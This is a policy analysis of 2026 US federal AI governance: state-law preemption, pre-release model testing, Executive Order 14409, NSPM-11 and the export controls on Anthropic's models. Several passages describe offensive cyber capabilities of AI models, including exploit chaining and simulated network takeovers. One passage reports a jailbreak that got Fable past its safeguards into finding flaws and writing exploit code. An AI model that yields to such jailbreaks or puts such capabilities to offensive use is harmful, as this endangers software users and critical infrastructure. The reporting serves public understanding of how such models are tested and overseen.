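| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 |
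| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| Recommend legislation to Congress | AI and science advisers | None |

The Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). Its only job is to challenge state laws in court. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

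Commerce's review was meant to identify state laws for the Justice Department's task force to challenge. At a minimum, the department had to list laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. A disclosure law such as California's could plausibly be included.

The broadband money comes from a federal programme that pays states to extend high-speed internet. States with onerous AI laws would lose access to funds not needed to build networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Every agency also had to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the grant.

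The other two agencies were to look for conflicts with federal law. The FTC would argue that a state requiring a model to change a truthful answer is requiring deception, which federal consumer law forbids. The FCC would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. Trump had ended one federal reporting requirement in January and was now considering another, largely to displace state rules.

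Several of these steps, including the broadband conditions and the start of the FCC's 90 days, depended on Commerce's review, which was late. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted in the spring that Commerce had still not published the review, which left companies unsure which laws the government would challenge next.

### Why the order cannot displace state law itself

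The Constitution makes itself, treaties, and statutes passed by Congress supreme over state law. A regulation can also override state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. A president's statement of policy cannot, so a California developer that stopped obeying SB 53 because of the December order would have no defence in court.

The order therefore works through other institutions, each with its own limits. The task force has to persuade judges, and without a general federal law on frontier AI, state rules have little to conflict with. The argument that states are regulating beyond their borders is also weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

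Congress controls federal spending, so agencies generally cannot add funding conditions that it did not authorise. Courts also expect a condition to relate to the purpose of the grant, which probably explains why the order requires Commerce's notice on broadband funds to describe how differing state AI laws threaten the broadband programme.

In a policy statement, the FTC explains to companies how it interprets the law, but the statement does not bind courts. The FCC could issue a binding rule, but it would have to show that its main statute, which was written for telephone and broadcasting companies, covers AI developers.

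### One national standard, or fifty sets of rules

Trump's main argument was that fifty sets of rules are harder and more expensive to follow than one, especially for start-ups, which can't afford a legal team for each state. This is more convincing for a state law on the use of AI in hiring, which can affect almost any business, than for California's safety law, which puts its heaviest duties on a handful of very large developers that can easily afford to comply.

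A better argument for a national standard, at least for frontier models, is that developers usually train one model for the whole country. If California requires a change in how they build it, people in Texas get the changed model without having had a vote on the requirement. Unlike the states, the federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

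One argument for leaving states free to regulate AI is that there is no federal standard, so overriding their laws would leave many risks with no rules. States can also act sooner than Congress and try different approaches, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. If state rules differ only in strictness, a company can often follow the strictest everywhere instead of making a different version of its product for each state.

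The two sides are therefore arguing largely about what would replace the state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 offered audits of the leading AI companies in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, but unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

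### The March 2026 framework and the Colorado case

In the legislative framework it published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on developers. It also advised against creating a new federal regulator for AI, preferring to leave the work to existing agencies. Under the December order, the recommendation to Congress could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or a state's own use of AI. Those exemptions applied only to the recommendation, so the task force could still sue over such laws.

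Like the Action Plan, the framework has no legal force, and Congress had not enacted it by December 2026. The technology industry was still campaigning for a single rulebook in late November, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Congress was by then considering a federal "floor". This usually means a minimum standard that states may exceed, so it would not give companies the uniformity they want. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, but thought those gains could lead to a federal standard.

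On 24 April 2026 the federal government joined a lawsuit against a state AI law for the first time, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026). The Justice Department intervened in a suit that xAI had filed on 9 April to block Colorado's SB24-205. The law, enacted in May 2024, requires companies that build or use AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as employment. It was due at the time to take effect on 30 June 2026.

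The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law requires companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a system that ignores race or sex still produces worse results for one group. The department argued that companies could comply only by discriminating by race or sex. It also objected that the law permits some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

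The first of these claims may be too broad. A company can sometimes reduce a disparate impact without treating anyone differently by race, such as by dropping a question that has nothing to do with the job. Federal employment law has also long restricted practices with an unjustified disparate impact, so a broad ruling against Colorado could endanger federal statutes. A ruling based on the narrower objection to the diversity exemption would put fewer other laws at risk.

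Colorado was still "the test case" in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. But it is a poor test for frontier oversight, because the department's equal protection argument does not obviously apply to a law like California's, which requires developers to disclose safety plans and incidents and does not regulate how their models treat different groups. To remove such a law, the administration would have to win on free speech or interstate commerce arguments, or persuade Congress to act.

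## The turn to pre-release testing, April to June 2026

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. That same month, senior officials concluded from a new AI model that the government needed to see the most capable models before they became widely available. By early June, the Commerce Department had testing agreements with five leading developers, and Trump had signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine models before release.

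### Claude Mythos and the official reaction

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

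Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials but designed this arrangement itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, says Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16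 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result showed that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had access, but not whether it could take over a bank's network.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes their main evidence, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 finished the network attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos in six, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts. But if the sceptics were right about GPT-5.5, the government had more reason to act, because it could not rely on every developer to be as cautious as Anthropic had been.

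On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). That Friday, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own choice, which would last until it had better safeguards.

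The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after their dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was challenging the label in court. Even so, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes a source familiar with Bessent's thinking, who said Bessent understood that Anthropic was a private company but saw a role for government.

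Within two weeks the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the White House's reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). No published rule gave the White House a say in who could use the model, or set out what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy the White House.

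### How far the administration changed course

Officials considered several ways to make this more formal. The Office of the National Cyber Director discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. This plan predated Mythos, according to one source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), so the model seems to have sped up work already under way. Other officials wanted the government to get new models first but not have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

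Hassett went furthest, saying on 6 May that future models might go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let a company sell a drug, so the comparison implied that developers would need a licence to release a model. Wiles reportedly played down the remark inside the administration.

Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who called the shift "a 180". That describes the rhetoric fairly, but the change in practice was smaller. CAISI had kept testing American models throughout, and the 2025 Action Plan had endorsed the work. The Commerce Department had told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, and Mythos had now shown that the cybersecurity risk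 was real. Mythos also threatened banks and military networks, which the administration wanted to protect even though it had little interest in AI safety for its own sake.

The administration remained split between economic and technology advisers, who worried about delaying new models, and security officials, who worried about a major cyber attack. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's science council, argued that Chinese models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months whatever the government did to American ones. He wanted it to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

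Axios reported that the large developers saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures.

### The testing agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI now had agreements with five leading developers, though not Meta.

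NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what they allow:

- CAISI can test models before and after public release, and do joint research with the developers.
- Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model is able to do, instead of how often it refuses.
- Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.
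- Testing can take place in classified settings, where the staff can use secret information about weapons or cyber operations.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release. Companies decide for themselves whether to fix what CAISI finds.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The figure may include tests done after release as well as before, since the announcement mentions both just before giving it. Under Biden, NIST had published only two joint tests of unreleased models, and its later reports on DeepSeek and Kimi covered Chinese models. The public therefore has very little evidence of what CAISI found in American models, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

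In January 2026 Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the centre. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged the centre underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May. The department did not explain why, and the link later led to CAISI's site. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, connected the deletion to a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who would test models. The deletion is weak evidence of such a struggle, but the draft order then circulating did give the most important decision to the NSA.

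### The signing that Trump cancelled

The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's chief executive Elon Musk had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) says Sacks and Zuckerberg played key roles in the lobbying. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft, also cites reports of a more mundane problem,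 that the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that federal reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. Others had narrower objections. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, but some in the industry wanted a maximum of 14. One industry source asked why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually handle, and whether a company could still share its model with allied governments for their own tests during the 90 days.

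A 90-day review period would also have strained the testers. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would have had about six models under test at any time if each review lasted the full 90 days, and about two if each lasted 30.

Bessent, Wiles and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had wanted the order, as had part of Trump's political base. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory.

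Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, 12 days late. The two texts are nearly identical, as *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) noted at the time.

| Provision | Draft of May 2026 | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role in the testing section | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
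| Who designates covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | Same |
| How the designation works | Threshold set through a classified process | Same |
| Who chooses trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Same |
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse | Led by the Treasury, due in 30 days | Same |
| Criminal enforcement | Priority for existing laws | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Testing section does not authorise it | Same |

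The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies the same two changes. The objectors had cut the maximum length of a review by two thirds, but they had not removed the Treasury's role or the voluntary review that Sacks feared would become compulsory. Sacks nevertheless praised the signed order.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

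Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise protecting military, national security and civilian federal networks. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help state authorities and critical infrastructure operators get better security tools, which could include the most capable AI models. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need such tools.

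The Treasury had the same 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director and willing companies. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that organisations do not duplicate or disrupt each other's scans. It is then meant to check that the reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. The last two jobs are especially important when a model can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks, because software maintainers cannot fix them all at once.

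The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to two problems. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Gathering details of models and unrepaired flaws in federal systems would also give attackers an attractive target.

Section 3, on frontier models, required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified benchmarking process by 1 August to test models' advanced cyber abilities. The process would also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department.

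Unlike the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 training operations, this one could cover a small model with dangerous hacking skills and leave out a huge model without them. But companies cannot calculate for themselves whether a model meets it, so the order lets developers ask the government during development whether a model is covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

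The designation depends only on a model's cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can still test for other dangers under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI.

The same three agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order left the details to the framework, which agencies wrote that summer.

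Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit further crimes. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and mentions the use of AI agents to take data. Görgen, writing about the identical passage in the draft, complained that users faced criminal liability while developers faced only voluntary rules. The contrast is real, but the order creates no new crime, so those users could already have been imprisoned for the same acts.

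### When the 30 days end

Accounts of the order disagree about which release the 30 days precede. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) and a Hoover Institution commentary describe a review before public release, while BGR and the Congressional Research Service describe one before release to trusted partners.

The text supports the second reading. Section 3(b)(ii) provides for access of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". For a developer that releases a model in stages, the sequence is:

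1. The developer asks whether its model is covered, and the director of the NSA decides.
2. The government has access for up to 30 days.
3. Trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer releases it to the public, if it chooses to.

The order sets no interval between the last two steps, so the government might have a model for much longer than 30 days before the public does, or for hardly any longer if the developer moves quickly. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a single day would comply with the order.

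For example, many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement on 7 April. Under the order, the government would have had access before they did, probably in February or March. If the period were instead counted back from public release, it would still not have begun in April, because Anthropic had no plan to release the model generally.

The order does not say what happens when a developer skips the trusted partners and releases a covered model straight to the public.

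### The national security memorandum of 5 June

Three days after signing the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on defence and intelligence uses of AI that replaced Biden's NSM-25. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also rescinds the guidance associated with NSM-25. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes NSM-25 as outdated and full of "ideological mandates".

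The published text of NSPM-11 omits NSM-25's instructions to the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department on testing private companies' models, and it is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI's role as the main contact for developers now depends on the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the centre's own agreements, which a later secretary could change without the president's involvement. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign some of the omitted testing duties.

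The new memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. Military and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The NSA and other agencies also had to offer willing companies help protecting their models, which could include joint red-teaming, staff vetting and threat intelligence.

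The memorandum's firmest provisions concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Klare connects these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

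The memorandum requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy law, and forbids unlawful surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls this "lip service". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance is already illegal. But the memorandum also requires officials to write a governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, consistent where appropriate with OMB's rules for civilian agencies. How much protection the memorandum gives will depend largely on that policy.

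### Whether the order does too little

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expresses doubt that the order will change what developers do. The five companies with CAISI agreements were already letting the government test their models, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. Developers could still refuse testing. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government might define covered models too narrowly or find that 30 days is too short to detect the risks.

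CSIS also criticises the order for having the Treasury lead the clearinghouse, although most of the government's technical cybersecurity expertise is elsewhere, and for giving the White House chief of staff a consulting role in testing. The second criticism may be overstated, because the order has the chief of staff act through the National Cyber Director, whose job is cybersecurity policy.

Secrecy is a harder problem. If the NSA tests a model and finds it dangerous, the order doesn't require anyone to tell the public, and the developer may still release it. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, which publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The test details probably have to be classified, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. It is less clear why the list of tested models should be secret.

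Even thorough testing would leave much other work to do. Rob van der Veer, a security specialist whom Goldman quotes, supports vetting models but advises organisations to design their systems "as if the model can still fail". The order's work on federal networks and software repairs is consistent with that advice, and this work may do more good than the model reviews that got most of the attention.

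### Whether it could grow into licensing

NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks welcomed the signed order because, he said, it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. The text is weaker than that, since section 3(c) provides only that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority to require a licence. But Congress could still create a licence requirement by statute, and Trump or a later president could remove the provision with a new order.

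The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much it sets up, including secret NSA benchmarks and a set period for government review. Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), likewise thinks the order could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. A licensing system would need a definition of the models it covers, tests for those models and staff to run the tests. Once the order has produced all three, making the review compulsory would take much less work, though it would still require a law allowing it.

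Pressure could also make the review compulsory in practice. TechTarget questions whether companies that sell to the government, or hope to, will feel free to refuse. NSPM-11 adds to that doubt because it directs agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". The government also helps choose trusted partners, which gives it further influence because a company left off the list would get the best defensive tools later than its competitors.

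Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, but they think the risk is worth taking. Without an agreed process, they argue, officials would still seek access to powerful models, but through private channels and on terms that varied from case to case. The White House's private objection to Anthropic's plans for Mythos supports this claim. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect a government without a plan to overreact after a serious AI-enabled attack.

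Such interventions continued after the order. By 9 July, five weeks after it was signed, the Congressional Research Service was contrasting the voluntary review with the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities.

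## The unpublished testing framework, June to September 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. While they were working on it, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its test reports and used export controls to take a newly released model off the market. Officials finished the framework on time and decided to keep it private.

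### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story. The Journal linked the instruction to growing worry that people could use models such as Mythos to launch cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

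The White House gave no reason of its own. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials reportedly thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible", in a letter released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). His main example was CAISI's DeepSeek work, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise have used. Keeping such findings secret does little good, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run similar tests.

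By July CAISI was publishing on Chinese models again. It assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, and Khanna quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST also lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but none of an American model in the same months. CAISI had apparently published no test of an unreleased American model since Biden left office, so for those models the instruction mostly continued existing practice.

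The centre was also short of leaders who could argue its case. In April the White House had removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took charge temporarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

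### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

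Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Accounts of the reason differ. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, for which officials had given it only verbal evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sy and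 Hudgins reported for PBS that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House on the day of the letter. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

The jailbreak looks like a weak reason on its own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried also wrote the same exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

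Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that such work was CAISI's responsibility, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

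Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also confirmed the change on X.

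By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. In his letter, Lutnick also cited the company's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Commerce could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke those promises (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

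The administration had therefore used binding power within ten days of creating its voluntary scheme. The order's testing section did not authorise mandatory licensing, but Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a different law. If the government did approve Fable's release, cooperation had not protected Anthropic.

The government asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June and launched the model publicly on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

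At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Participation is still legally voluntary, but a developer that refuses can expect officials to consider using those tools.

### Whether the controls were lawful

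Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce can issue a letter quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve it.

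Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision. The other is a BIS regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

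The main difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends prompts and receives answers, while the model stays on the provider's machines. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Its 2025 diffusion rule controlled the transfer of model weights but not ordinary use of the models. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

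Another problem with the regulation on military intelligence is that it concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's requirement applied equally to a Canadian office worker and a Russian intelligence officer.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. Lutnick then withdrew it, which left the company with nothing to challenge, so the legal question may stay open until Commerce issues a similar directive. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

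### What is known of the framework

A White House official, whom Axios did not name, said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. Nobody could scan or photograph the text, so the companies had to rely largely on memory.

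Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from reporters' anonymous sources, especially those for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The table separates their accounts from the order and the government's own statements.

| Matter | The order and government statements | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | The director of the NSA decides, using a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
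| Open models | No public statement | Left out, and the text disclaims any restriction on them after release |
| Who reviews models | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process | Officials from several offices |
| What developers submit | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | A version as close to public release as possible |
| Security during the review | Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
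| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise, but companies reportedly still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

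The limit on employees' access is also ambiguous, because Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted the limit as including the developer's own staff. The limit would then restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model for up to 30 days, which no earlier federal instrument had done. If it applies only to government testers, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks and theft.

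### Classified, or only withheld

Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. The White House official confirmed this in August, saying that officials would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified. That was the closest the White House came to giving a reason for not publishing the framework. It did not answer when Semafor asked for one, according to *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials had meanwhile told the invited companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

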